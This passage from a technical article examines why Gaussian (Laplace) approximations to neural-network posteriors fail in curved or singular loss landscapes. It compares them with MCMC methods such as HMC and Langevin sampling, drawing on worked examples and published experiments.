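All three estimates use derivatives at the fitted parameters to describe a whole region of parameter space. This works only if the curvature of the loss stays roughly constant across the region that contains most of the posterior probability. In neural networks, the curvature often changes well inside that region.

### The Laplace approximation

Let E(θ) = N·L(θ) + (δ/2)·‖θ‖², so that the posterior is proportional to exp(−E(θ)), and let u = θ − θ̂ be the displacement from the fitted value. The Taylor series of E around θ̂ is

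E(θ) = E(θ̂) + ½uᵀAu + cubic terms + quartic terms + …, with A = N·H + δI.

The expansion has no linear term because the gradient of E is zero at θ̂. As in the one-parameter case, dropping everything after the quadratic term leaves a Gaussian, here with mean θ̂ and covariance A⁻¹. This is the Laplace estimate with a prior.

The same step gives the normalising constant of the posterior, because a Gaussian integral has an exact formula:

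∫ exp(−E(θ)) dθ ≈ exp(−E(θ̂))·(2π)^(P/2)/√(det A).

Multiplying this by the constants of the prior and the likelihood gives the marginal likelihood. *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (MacKay, 1992) calls it the evidence and uses it to compare networks. The evidence correlated well with generalisation for models well matched to the problem.

### Quadratic over what distance?

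Any smooth loss with positive curvature at its minimum is approximately quadratic close enough to that minimum. The Laplace estimate also needs the loss to stay approximately quadratic over the width of the posterior. Consider one direction with curvature h, third derivative c and fourth derivative q. Without a prior, the estimated standard deviation is s = 1/√(Nh). At a distance s from the minimum, the quadratic term of N·L is ½, the cubic term is c/(6√N·h^1.5), and the quartic term is q/(24Nh²). The last two must be small compared with ½.

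The earlier coin example meets this condition. With 70 heads in 100 tosses, the cubic term is 3% of the quadratic one, and the Laplace standard deviation is off by less than 1%. With ten tosses, the cubic term is 9% of the quadratic one, and the error is 7%.

The quadratic approximation is much worse in flat directions, because the curvature h appears in the denominators. Suppose L(w) = 0.005w² + w⁴ and N = 1,000. The curvature at the minimum is 0.01, so the Laplace standard deviation is 1/√10 = 0.32. At that distance the quartic term is 10, which is 20 times the quadratic term. The exact posterior standard deviation is 0.10. The quadratic term dominates only when N is much larger than 20,000. If the curvature were 0.0001, N would have to be much larger than 200 million.

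A typical draw from a Gaussian in P dimensions lies about √P standard deviations from the centre, or about 305 for the digit classifier with 93,322 parameters. A step that long can take the network far outside the region where the expansion is accurate, even if the loss is quadratic within one standard deviation along each axis taken separately.

### A minimum with no curvature

If L(w) = w⁴, the second derivative at the minimum is zero, so the Laplace variance is infinite for every N. But the posterior is narrow. With a flat prior, it is proportional to exp(−N·w⁴). Substituting v = N^(1/4)·w gives exp(−v⁴), which doesn't depend on N. The standard deviation of v is 0.58, so that of w is 0.58·N^(−1/4), which is 0.18 for 100 examples and 0.058 for 10,000. A hundred times more data narrows the posterior by a factor of about three, instead of the usual ten.

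A simple regression can have a quartic loss near its minimum. Suppose the model predicts w²x, the inputs have a mean square of 2, the noise has variance 1, and the true w is zero. The expected loss is then w⁴ plus a constant. Its second derivative is zero at w = 0, so the inverse-Hessian estimate of the variance of w is infinite. The gradient of each example's loss contains a factor of w, so it is also zero there, and the gradient-covariance estimate is infinite too.

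A real training set adds a noise term −m·w² to the loss, where m is the average of input times noise and has standard deviation √(2/N). When m is negative, the fitted w is exactly zero. When m is positive, two values fit equally well, ±√(m/2). Over repeated datasets, half of the fits are exactly zero and the rest lie on either side, so their distribution is not Gaussian, however large N is.

The Laplace estimate is erratic here because it takes its curvature from m. With N = 10,000, if m is one standard deviation below zero, the estimated standard deviation of w is 0.059 and the exact value is 0.045. If m is only a tenth of a standard deviation below zero, the estimate is 0.19 and the exact value is 0.057.

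### Curved valleys

A network's loss has flat directions by construction. The ReLU activation leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so in a ReLU network we can double all the weights entering a hidden unit and halve all the weights leaving it without changing any output. Every hidden unit therefore gives a flat direction. Shalizi noted these symmetries in his list of conditions for the sandwich. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, prove that the Fisher information of a ReLU network is singular at every non-trivial setting of the weights.

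Even a model with two weights can have a curve of minima instead of a single one. Suppose the model predicts a·b·x, where a and b are the weights, the mean squared input is 1, the assumed noise variance is 1, and the best-fitting product ab is exactly 1. The average loss is then ½(ab − 1)² plus a constant, so every point on the hyperbola ab = 1 is a minimum. The Hessian at each of these points has eigenvalues a² + b² and 0. The non-zero eigenvalue is 2 at a = b = 1 and 100.01 at a = 10 and b = 0.1, although both points give the same function. The curvature at a minimum therefore depends partly on where along the hyperbola training stopped.

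The valley also bends, so the eigenvector with zero eigenvalue gives its direction only at the starting point. If we move in a straight line along that eigenvector from a = b = 1, adding t to a and subtracting t from b, the product ab becomes 1 − t² and the loss rises by ½t⁴, a fourth-power increase as in the previous example.

With a Gaussian prior of precision δ = 1, the posterior peaks at a = b = 0.995, where the product is 0.99, and at the mirror image with both signs reversed. The Gauss–Newton version of the Laplace estimate gives a variance of 1/199 across the valley and 1 along it. Under this estimate, the weight a has a mean of 0.995 and a standard deviation of 0.71. Its exact posterior has a mean of zero, because of the mirror image, and a standard deviation of about 1.2.

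Training may also stop at a point that is not a minimum. In the same model, the gradient is zero at a = b = 0, but the Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so this point is a saddle. The Hessian can also have a negative eigenvalue close to the valley. For example, if training stops where a = b and ab = 1.1, the curvature along the valley is −0.1. According to *Walking on the Fiber* (2025), the Hessian of an over-parameterised network is often not positive definite, and the regularisation used to fix this can introduce biases. The Gauss–Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues, but it drops the term that also describes how the valley bends.

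### Singular learning theory

A statistical model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and its Fisher information is positive definite everywhere. Otherwise it is singular. According to *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022), the posterior of a singular model contains singularities that no Gaussian can approximate. Sumio Watanabe developed a theory of singular models that uses volume instead of curvature.

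In a regular model, the parameter settings whose expected loss is within t of the minimum form approximately an ellipsoid for small t. Each of its P axes has a length proportional to √t, so its volume is proportional to t^(P/2). In a singular model, the volume of this region generally shrinks like t^λ, up to logarithmic factors, where λ is the learning coefficient (or real log canonical threshold). If the model can represent the true distribution, λ is at most P/2. For the loss w⁴, the region has width 2t^(1/4), so λ is 1/4 instead of 1/2. For a model that depends on two weights only through their product, λ is 1/2 instead of 1.

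If the true product ab is zero, the best parameters form a cross made up of the lines a = 0 and b = 0. At the centre of the cross, the Hessian is zero. The loss there is flat along each axis but not in any direction between them, so we can't split the parameter space into flat and curved subspaces. Points like this are called singular.

The learning coefficient also replaces P/2 in the marginal likelihood. In the Laplace formula, det A grows like N^P, so the negative log marginal likelihood is approximately N·L(θ̂) + (P/2)·log N. This is the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians use to choose between models. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2013) describes the general version for singular models, where λ·log N replaces the second term. The usual criterion can therefore penalise a network for parameters that have no effect.

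Murfet and colleagues estimated λ for a network with five hidden units and 21 parameters, using 1,000 examples and three target functions of increasing complexity. The estimates were 0.53, 0.54 and 0.56, whereas λ would be 10.5 if the network were regular. They calculate that, in the most complex case, λ would be 8 if the minima formed a smooth valley and the loss were quadratic across it. They conclude that the loss is not quadratic there.

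However, the estimates look too low. The constant that the network adds to its output is an ordinary parameter, so it alone contributes 1/2 to λ. That leaves about 0.06 for the other 20 parameters combined, even though the data come from a function with five separate creases. It seems more likely that the sampler explored only part of the posterior, which would make the estimate of λ too small.

The theory predicts that the average error of Bayesian predictions, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, is about λ/N. Murfet and colleagues tested this on small networks by fixing the early layers and treating only the last one or two as uncertain. They then measured the slope of the error against 1/N. Across four architectures, the slope was between 0.8 and 9.7 with MCMC and between 1.4 and 10.7 with the point estimate. With the Laplace approximation, the slope was infinite when the last two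 layers were uncertain and above 1,100 when only the last layer was.

The last-layer result probably had a numerical cause, such as inverting a nearly singular matrix with too little regularisation. It is not evidence that the loss has the wrong shape, because these networks were regressions with Gaussian noise and their outputs are linear in the last-layer weights. The loss is therefore exactly quadratic in those weights, so with a Gaussian prior a correctly computed Laplace posterior is exact and should match MCMC.

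Singular learning theory explains why the Gaussian approximation fails but does not supply error bars. Its learning coefficient measures how the volume of parameters with near-minimal loss scales with the loss tolerance, and does not give a covariance. Murfet and colleagues knew of no way to calculate the coefficient for modern deep networks. The standard results also assume that the model can represent the true distribution and that the loss is analytic, but the loss of a ReLU network has kinks and so is not analytic.

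### How much a prior helps

*Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) defends the Laplace approximation as a practical estimate around one trained solution and judges it by whether its predictions are useful. That is a fair standard for error bars on predictions, but useful predictions don't make the error bars on individual weights meaningful.

A prior gives every flat direction a finite variance, but a weak prior leaves the Gaussian wide along the valley, which soon curves away from it. A stronger prior keeps the Gaussian close to the fit but also shifts the fit. In the product model, δ = 50 would make the variance along the valley small enough that the average product of the sampled weights would be within 0.01 of the fitted product. But it would also pull the fitted product from 0.99 down to 0.5, even though the data determine the product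 to within 0.1.

Restricting the Gaussian to well-determined directions works better. In the product model, the data determine the product precisely, and its posterior is very close to a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1. The same holds in larger networks wherever the valley is smooth and the loss is quadratic across it. Moving across the valley changes the function, and the usual theory applies to those directions. The theory fails at crossings and in directions so weakly curved that the posterior is wide. But discarding the flat directions, like using the pseudoinverse, removes the uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs.

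### Why samples from the Gaussian predict badly

One way to get predictions from a Laplace posterior is to draw parameters from the Gaussian, run the network with each draw, and average the outputs. This goes wrong for the product model. The table gives the model's prediction at x = 1 from three methods, with δ = 1.

| Method | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.99 | 0.10 |
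| Draws from the Gaussian, original model | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Draws from the Gaussian, linearised model | 0.99 | 0.10 |

The second row is poor because the draws follow a straight line while the valley bends. The product is 0.49 for a draw one standard deviation along this line and −1.01 for a draw two standard deviations along it. About 16% of the draws predict the wrong sign. People call this underfitting because the average prediction fits the training data far worse than the fitted network does.

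The third row uses the same Gaussian but replaces the network with the first-order expansion from the delta method. Moving along the valley changes a and b by opposite amounts, which cancel to first order, so the large variance in that direction does not affect the linearized prediction.

Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, give a reason why the extra approximation should help. The Gauss–Newton matrix is the exact Hessian for a network that is linear in its parameters, so using it amounts to replacing the network with its linearised version. The resulting Gaussian is a posterior for the linearised model, so predictions should come from that model too. A classifier's linearised outputs still go through the usual function that turns them into probabilities.

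Their first example is a classifier with two parameters and the logit 5·tanh(wx + b), trained on data where the class changes from 0 to 1 as x increases. The exact posterior is skewed and covers only positive slopes w. The Gaussian approximation is symmetric, so it also covers negative slopes, which reverse the classifier. Draws with negative slopes give sensible predictions in the linearised model but badly wrong ones in the original.

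The table shows their results for convolutional networks with a Kronecker-factored posterior. The last row is the score for telling CIFAR-10 images apart from photographs of house numbers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Point estimate | Draws, original network | Draws, linearised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST accuracy | 91.39% | 84.42% | 92.25% |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | 80.92% | 21.74% | 81.37% |
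| CIFAR-10 log-loss | 0.605 | 2.114 | 0.601 |
| CIFAR-10 calibration error | 0.066 | 0.095 | 0.084 |
| Unfamiliar-image score | 0.792 | 0.689 | 0.843 |

Drawing from the original network gave the CIFAR-10 classifier a log-loss of 2.114, close to the 2.303 that comes from giving all ten classes equal probability. Immer and colleagues chose the prior precision separately for each method on validation data, so a badly chosen prior doesn't explain the high loss. An earlier method that also drew from the original network reached 80.78% accuracy, but by using damping, which narrows the Gaussian.

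Linearising repairs the damage from sampling the original network more than it improves on the point estimate. On CIFAR-10, the log-loss barely changed and the calibration error got worse, although the score for unfamiliar images rose. The linearised predictions had a lower log-loss than draws from the original network on each of eight small classification datasets, but the point estimate had a lower log-loss than the linearised predictions on five. The worst result was on handwritten digits, where the linearised log-loss was 0.250 and the point estimate's was 0.094. Refitting the Gaussian within the linearised model reduced the 0.250 to 0.150.

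### Directions that do not change the function

*Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) explains the success of linearisation geometrically. The Gauss–Newton matrix of the training data splits parameter space into its image, spanned by the eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues, and its kernel, the directions with eigenvalue zero. Moving in the image changes the linearised predictions on the training data, while moving in the kernel leaves them unchanged. The Gaussian has the prior's variance, 1/δ, in every kernel direction.

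In the linearised model, the kernel part of a draw does not change the training predictions. In the original network, a long step in a kernel direction does change them, because it leaves the curved surface of equivalent networks. If this causes the underfitting, shrinking the kernel should reduce it. Roy and colleagues shrank the kernel by adding training data while keeping the number of parameters fixed, which raises the rank of the matrix, and the underfitting became less pronounced.

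They also propose a method that follows the curve. It takes many small random steps, recomputing the Gauss–Newton matrix after each one, instead of drawing one long step from a Gaussian. A single step of this procedure gives the linearised Laplace method. The many-step version fitted the data better in their experiments, but Hauberg, one of the co-authors, said in his 2026 lecture that it took too much computation to be worthwhile.

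Later work by the same group uses the kernel as the source of uncertainty, since it contains the directions that matter mainly for unfamiliar inputs. The method draws a random vector, projects it onto the kernel and adds it to the fitted parameters. Forming the whole matrix would be impractical, so the method projects onto the kernel of each minibatch in turn, and repeated passes converge to a vector that lies in all of these kernels. Hauberg reports that this improved the detection of unfamiliar images in a network with 28 million parameters and left performance on familiar images unchanged. He also told his audience that the group did not currently recommend its own methods.

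The projection assumes that the training data have little noise. It gives zero variance to every direction that the training data affect at all, so it can't reproduce the 0.1 in the product model, which comes from noise in the labels.

### The volume of a basin

The posterior normalising constant is a kind of volume, and measuring volumes directly avoids assuming that the loss is quadratic. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) measures the volume of the region around a trained network in which its behaviour stays almost the same. The region includes a point if the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions stays within 0.01 nats all along the straight line from the trained network to that point.

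The basic estimator repeatedly picks a random direction and finds the distance r at which the divergence reaches the cutoff. The volume of a region in P dimensions is proportional to the average of r^P. This estimator is unbiased, but in practice its result is almost always far too small.

For example, suppose the region is an ellipsoid with half of its semi-axes of length 1 and half of length 0.01. A random direction has a component along every axis, so it soon leaves the region because of the short ones. The distance from the center to the boundary is nearly always close to 0.014, whereas a ball with the same volume as the ellipsoid would have radius 0.1. The estimated volume is therefore too small by a factor of about 10^4,086 for a network with 4,810 parameters, and by about 26 million orders of magnitude for one with 31 million. A few extremely rare directions would correct the average,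 but we would not find them in any feasible number of draws.

Scherlis and Belrose reduced the error by sampling flatter directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. They tested this on a digit classifier with 4,810 parameters, an image classifier with 3.4 million and the language model Pythia 31M. They also replaced ordinary volume with probability under the Gaussian distribution of the initial weights, because weights that have no effect, such as those attached to always-black pixels, give some regions infinite volume. They estimated the probability that a random initialisation would land in the region around the trained Pythia network as one in 10^360,000,000.

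The true volumes are unknown, but the chance of overestimating one by m orders of magnitude is at most one in 10^m, so a larger estimate is almost certainly a better one. Using Adam's averaged squared gradients to choose the directions raised the estimate for Pythia by several standard deviations of the basic method's results. The basic method's estimate was therefore too low by at least that much, and possibly by far more.

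If the loss were quadratic, the region would be an ellipsoid, and directions chosen with the full Hessian would give its exact volume. On the digit classifier, the full Hessian of the divergence, with its small eigenvalues adjusted for stability, did hardly better than random directions, while its diagonal alone did much better. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the region may not extend furthest in the directions that are flattest at the centre. This would happen if the region were a curved valley.

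They also found that the estimated volume grew as the cutoff raised to the power P/2 over a wide range, as it would for a quadratic loss. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because almost every random direction includes some steep component, and the loss along it is quadratic for small distances even if other directions are completely flat. For example, the product model has a learning coefficient of 1/2, but random straight lines from its minimum would give a power of 1.

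### A test based on the training loss

The Gaussian makes a prediction about the training loss that we can check. If u is a draw from it, the quadratic approximation gives N·(L(θ̂ + u) − L(θ̂)) an average value of

½·tr(N·H·A⁻¹) = ½·Σⱼ sⱼ/(sⱼ + δ) = γ/2,

where s₁, …, s_P are the eigenvalues of N·H and γ is the number of well-determined directions from the earlier discussion of marginal likelihood. With a weak prior and no flat directions, γ is close to P and the average rise is P/2. The test works as follows:

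1. Draw about 20 parameter vectors from the Gaussian.
2. Compute the training loss of the original network, not the linearised one, for each draw.
3. Subtract the loss at the fitted value, average the differences and multiply by N.
4. Compare the result with γ/2.

A few draws are enough for a large network, because the rise in loss has a standard deviation of at most √(P/2) across draws. For the digit classifier with a weak prior, the expected rise would be 46,661 with a standard deviation of 216. Each draw takes one pass through the training data and needs no further derivatives.

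In the product model, the predicted rise in N·L is γ/2 = 0.5, but draws from the Gaussian raise it by 38 on average, so the test easily detects the curved valley. For the loss 0.005w² + w⁴ with 1,000 examples, the predicted rise is 0.5 and the actual rise is 30.5. The test also detects errors in scale. In the regression where the residual variance was a quarter of the assumed variance, the gradient-covariance estimate gave θ a variance of 0.04. Draws with that variance raise N·L by 2, while draws from a correct posterior would raise it by 0.5.

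Errors can cancel in the average, so a Gaussian that is too narrow in the steep directions and too wide in the flat ones could pass the test. To catch this, it is worth drawing samples separately along the steep and the flat eigenvectors. The test also does not cover other minima, or predictions on inputs unlike the training data.

A rough version of this check needs no draws, because the average loss per example should rise by γ/(2N). For the digit classifier with 60,000 images, this would be 0.78 nats if all 93,322 parameters were well determined, about three times its final training objective of 0.257. The loss is unlikely to stay quadratic over such a rise. Scherlis and Belrose found that the Hessian was a poor guide to the shape of the region at a cutoff of only 0.01 nats. The digit classifier's strong weight decay makes γ much smaller, which is one reason its estimates behaved well.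 A network with 4,810 parameters and 5,000 training examples would have an expected rise of up to 0.48 nats.

We can make a related measurement with samples from the exact posterior. Murfet and colleagues explain that if we raise the likelihood to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, the average of N·L rises by about λ for each unit of T. For a quadratic loss λ is P/2, and for the loss w⁴ it is 1/4. The slope therefore measures how many parameters matter, even where no Gaussian fits the posterior, provided the sampler has explored it properly.

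## How do the estimates compare with MCMC?

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) moves through parameter space and records the settings it visits, spending time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The covariance of the recorded settings estimates the posterior covariance without assuming that the loss is quadratic, so MCMC is the natural reference for any estimate of the posterior spread, provided that the sampler has explored the posterior properly.

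### A random walk with a rejection rule

The oldest version is the Metropolis algorithm of 1953. Write the posterior as exp(−E(θ)) up to a constant, where E is the summed training loss plus the weight-decay penalty. Each step works as follows:

1. Propose a small random change to the current parameters θ, which gives θ′.
2. Compute E(θ′).
3. Move to θ′ with probability min(1, exp(E(θ) − E(θ′))). Otherwise, stay at θ and record it again.

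The rule uses only the ratio of two posterior probabilities, so the unknown normalising constant cancels. It also makes the walk visit each point in proportion to its posterior probability. If θ′ is a quarter as probable as θ, the rule accepts every proposed move from θ′ to θ and a quarter of those from θ to θ′. Moves in the two directions balance when the walk is at θ four times as often as at θ′.

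No step of the walk uses a derivative at the fitted value. For the earlier loss 0.005w² + w⁴ with N = 1,000, the Laplace standard deviation was 0.32 and the exact one was 0.10. From w = 0.1, where E = 0.15, the walk accepts a move to 0.2 with probability 0.19, but it accepts a move to 0.32 only about once in 50,000 attempts. The quartic term therefore limits how far the walk spreads, but it doesn't affect the Laplace estimate, which uses only the curvature at the fitted value.

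### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Small random steps explore a high-dimensional posterior very slowly. Neal (2022), in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, calls random-walk Metropolis hopelessly slow for anything but toy networks. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses the gradient of E to travel much further before each accept-or-reject decision. It treats θ as the position of a ball rolling over the surface E:

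1. Draw a random momentum r from a standard Gaussian.
2. Follow the ball for many small steps of size ε. Each step changes r by −(ε/2)∇E, then θ by εr, then r by −(ε/2)∇E at the new position.
3. Accept the end point with probability min(1, exp(old total − new total)), where the total is E(θ) + ½‖r‖².

An exact simulation would conserve the total energy, so HMC would accept every end point. Simulating in small steps introduces an error, which the third step corrects for. For a convolutional network with 239,370 parameters, Neal found that the error in the log probability oscillated within about 0.3 of zero over 100 steps instead of accumulating.

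The number of gradient computations HMC needs depends on the shape of the posterior. The simulation becomes unstable if the step size ε is more than twice the standard deviation in the narrowest direction, and the ball must travel about 1.6 standard deviations in the widest direction to reach an almost independent point. One of the small regression networks discussed below has Hessian eigenvalues from 1.0 to 14,648, so its largest standard deviation is 121 times its smallest. HMC then needs at least 95 gradient computations per independent draw, whereas a random walk would need on the order of 121² ≈ 15,000 steps.

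Each gradient needs a pass through the whole training set. Neal's run on the 239,370-parameter network made 500 HMC updates, each with 200 passes through 45,000 images, and took 11 days on one graphics card.

### Langevin sampling with minibatches

Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics replaces the full gradient with a minibatch estimate ĝ of ∇E, scaled up to the full dataset. Each step is

θ ← θ − (ε/2)·ĝ + √ε·ξ,

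where ξ is fresh Gaussian noise. This is ordinary stochastic gradient descent plus noise of a prescribed size, and without the noise it would settle near a minimum.

The method has no accept-or-reject step because the ratio of posterior probabilities is hard to compute from a minibatch. *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* explains the usual remedy, which is to shrink the step size ε so that the steps sum to infinity but their squares sum to a finite number, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The injected noise has variance ε, while the minibatch noise adds variance proportional to ε², so the minibatch noise becomes negligible as ε falls.

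With a fixed ε, the minibatch noise widens the posterior by an amount that depends on the gradient covariance G. In the 100-example regression with a correct noise variance, H = G = 1 and the posterior variance is 0.01. Batches of ten give a gradient noise variance of N²G/10 = 1,000. With ε = 0.001, the sampler settles at a variance of

(1 + 1000ε/4) / (100·(1 − 100ε/4)) = 0.0128,

which is 28% too large. Reducing ε to 0.0001 cuts the error to 3% but makes the exploration ten times slower. A minibatch sampler can therefore be a poor reference for G-based estimates, since its own error contains G.

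### What R-hat measures

A chain of draws doesn't reveal which regions it has missed. The standard check runs several chains from different starting points and compares them, one quantity at a time. If W is the average variance within a chain, V the variance of the chain averages and n the number of draws per chain, then

R̂ = √((n − 1)/n + V/W).

If all the chains explore the same distribution, V is tiny and R̂ is close to 1. If two chains have means of +1 and −1 and each has a standard deviation of 0.1, V/W is 200 and R̂ is 14.

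The acceptable value of R̂ is a convention. At 1.1, the chain averages scatter by almost half a standard deviation, and at 1.01 by about a seventh. In *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?*, a discussion on the forum of the statistical software Stan, contributors note that current statistical advice favours 1.01, or 1.05 at most.

A low R̂ is necessary but not sufficient to show that the chains have sampled the whole posterior. In the earlier product model, which predicts abx, the posterior has two mirror-image halves, around a = b = 1 and a = b = −1. To cross between them, a chain has to pass through a point at least 10²¹ times less probable than the peak. Four chains started in the positive half would stay there and agree with each other, giving R̂ close to 1 for both weights, but they would miss half of the posterior.

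### HMC on a residual network

Izmailov and colleagues (2021) ran the largest test of this kind in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* They ran full-batch HMC on practical networks, including ResNet-20 (an image classifier with about 270,000 parameters) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a recurrent network on IMDB film reviews. They aimed for accuracy regardless of how much computation it took. Approximating the CIFAR-10 posterior took 60 million passes through the data on 512 TPU chips, while most papers on Bayesian networks use at most a few thousand passes.

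Averaging predictions over the draws worked better than both standard training and ensembles of separately trained networks on ordinary test data, but surprisingly poorly when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data. Ensembles and stochastic-gradient Langevin sampling gave predictions about equally close to HMC's. Variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior by optimisation, gave predictions further from HMC's than the ensembles' were.

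The chains mixed much better in predictions than in weights. On CIFAR-10, 91% of the predicted class probabilities had an R̂ below 1.1, and on IMDB 98% did. Most weights also had a low R̂, but for some it was very large, which shows that the chains were sampling from different distributions in weight space.

Matthew Hoffman, a co-author, discussed this in the Stan forum thread. He pictures the posterior as a shell of finely veined marble, where the shell is the region typical of the prior and the veins are the settings that fit the training data. A weight that has almost no effect on the fit follows the prior in every chain, so its R̂ is low whether or not the chains have mixed. The predictions mixed almost perfectly but not quite, so relabelled hidden units were not the only obstacle to mixing. He was still unsure whether anyone had drawn an unbiased sample from the posterior of a finite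 network.

### Bushnaq's objection

In the forum post *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, Lucius Bushnaq argues that the chains do not cover the posterior. He finds it implausible that the HMC average generalised worse than ordinary training, as claimed, because Bayesian updating is the best possible use of the data, and because simple functions, which generalise well, occupy exponentially more of weight space than complex ones. He therefore suspects that the chains jump quickly between basins and spend too little time in the large ones. Predictions could then agree across chains even if the chains sampled the basins in the wrong proportions. The bad R̂ values in weight space seem to him to confirm this suspicion.

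HMC did better than standard training on ordinary test data and fell behind only on shifted data, so the starting claim is largely mistaken. Bayesian averaging isn't guaranteed to do better there, because the guarantee assumes that the prior and the model are right.

The proposed mechanism is doubtful too. A chain that jumped freely between basins would, in the long run, visit them in the right proportions, because the accept-or-reject step enforces this, and it would have a low R̂ in weight space. The large R̂ values suggest instead that the chains cannot get from one region to another. In that case, how much each basin counts in the average depends on where the chains started rather than on the basin's volume.

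Bushnaq is right, however, that agreement between predictions does not show that the chains have covered weight space. Hoffman concedes the same point, though not in reply to him. The published draws are therefore a fair reference for checking a covariance estimate's predictions, but for weights they describe at best the region around each chain.

### Why individual weights are hard to compare

Swapping two hidden units leaves the function unchanged, so a layer of 64 units has 64! ≈ 10⁸⁹ equivalent orderings, each with its own copy of every basin. A perfect sampler would visit all the copies, so every unit in the layer would have the same distribution of incoming weights.

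Suppose two hidden units have incoming weights of 1 and 3, and the data determine each to within 0.1. A sampler that visits both orderings equally gives each weight a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.005. The Laplace estimate of 0.1 then looks ten times too small, although it correctly describes the uncertainty about the function. A chain that stays in one ordering would also give 0.1. In a weight-by-weight comparison, the Laplace estimate therefore looks worse the better the chain moves between orderings.

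We see the same effect in the product model, where we can compute the posterior numerically instead of approximating it with a sampler. The table uses the earlier settings, with a prior precision of 1 and a prediction at x = 1. The Gaussian is the Gauss–Newton Laplace estimate, with the delta method for the prediction.

| Quantity | Laplace estimate | Exact, positive half | Exact, both halves |
|---|---|---|---|
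| Mean of a | 0.995 | 1.09 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of a | 0.71 | 0.48 | 1.2 |
| Correlation of a and b | −0.99 | −0.85 | +0.70 |
| Standard deviation of the prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The Laplace estimate understates the uncertainty in *a* and gets the sign of the correlation wrong when compared with the whole posterior. Compared with only the half that contains the fit, it overstates the uncertainty in *a* but gets the sign right. The prediction is the same in all three columns.

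### Posterior covariances measured from samples

Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, asked whether the parameters of a trained network are strongly correlated under the posterior, as MacKay had found for very small networks. He drew HMC samples for networks of about 1,000 parameters on a two-class problem, varying the number of layers. To isolate one basin, he fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the samples and kept the component with the most weight. He then measured how much worse a Gaussian with a diagonal covariance matrix fit this component than one with a full covariance matrix.

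Farquhar found that the loss from ignoring correlations was large for shallow networks and fell rapidly as he added layers, whichever activation function he used. He warns that the samples from his deepest ReLU networks are less reliable, because those networks had a test accuracy below 95%, compared with 99% for the others. He kept the number of parameters fixed, so the deeper networks were also narrower, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of depth and width.

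Farquhar then examined the draws published by Izmailov and colleagues, one chain at a time, in layers of up to 1,000 parameters. Most of the recurrent network's layers and many of ResNet-20's had nearly diagonal covariances, but ResNet-20's middle and later layers, and its layers with more than 100 parameters, showed more correlation. Each chain had only 240 draws for CIFAR-10, 150 for CIFAR-100 and 400 for IMDB, and he notes that some of these correlations could be estimation error.

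The small number of draws can also hide real correlations. With 150 independent draws, the estimated correlation of two unrelated parameters has a standard deviation of about 0.08. If 1,000 parameters each had a true correlation of 0.05 with every other, no single entry would stand out from the noise, but the variance of their sum would be 1 + 999 × 0.05 ≈ 51 times what it would be for independent parameters. A covariance matrix that looks diagonal can therefore give badly wrong error bars for a prediction that depends on many weights. These measurements also leave out correlations between layers, such as the one between a and b in the product model.

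### Ensembles of chains from trained networks

*Microcanonical Langevin ensembles*, introduced in a 2025 paper of that name on small networks, first train several networks in the ordinary way from different starting points, then run a sampler from each. The sampler uses microcanonical dynamics, which move the parameters at constant speed. The gradient steers the direction, and a little noise in the direction keeps the path from repeating.

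*Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) reports the computation used for sampling on a standard benchmark, with networks of about 700 parameters. Each of ten chains runs 50,000 tuning steps and then 10,000 sampling steps, keeping every tenth sample. Every step uses the full dataset, so the ten chains together need at least 600,000 passes through the data. The paper compares this with minibatch samplers that use batches of 256, run once with the same number of steps and once with the same number of passes, which takes many more steps.

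The chains start at trained networks, which suits a test of Gaussian estimates because we can compute the Laplace estimate for the basin where each chain begins. But even 1,000 draws are too few to estimate a full covariance matrix accurately. With 700 parameters and true eigenvalues all equal to 1, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance would range from about 0.03 to 3.4, according to the Marchenko–Pastur law from the discussion of shrinkage. Estimates of individual variances are much more accurate, with an error of about 4% if the draws are independent.

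### Tests of the identity covariance

Grünefeld and colleagues made the most direct comparison with MCMC, but mainly to defend their use of an identity covariance, which makes the variance of a prediction proportional to ‖φ‖². They give three arguments for this choice.

The training data of large language models are usually unavailable, so anyone who wants a curvature matrix has to compute it from other text. The resulting error depends on the text they choose, unlike the error from using the identity matrix, which doesn't depend on any data. Most eigenvalues of a large network's Hessian are also near zero, so after damping, its inverse is close to a multiple of the identity. In related tasks, such as tracing a model's behaviour to its training examples, the identity has done as well as more elaborate matrices.

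The second argument is weak for familiar inputs. The inverse is close to the identity in most directions, but the gradients of these inputs lie mostly in the few directions where it isn't, as experiments by Nilsen's group showed for training and test images. The argument works better for unfamiliar inputs, where it implies that the error bar comes from the prior.

To test the first argument, they trained a classifier with 1,185 parameters on three symmetric problems with two inputs and computed G from only the top or only the bottom half of the data. With nested rings as classes, the average uncertainty should be the same in the top and bottom halves of the input space. The ratio of top to bottom was 1.06 with the identity matrix, 0.05 with G from the top half and 19 with G from the bottom half. Each partial G gave much lower uncertainty in the half it was computed from.

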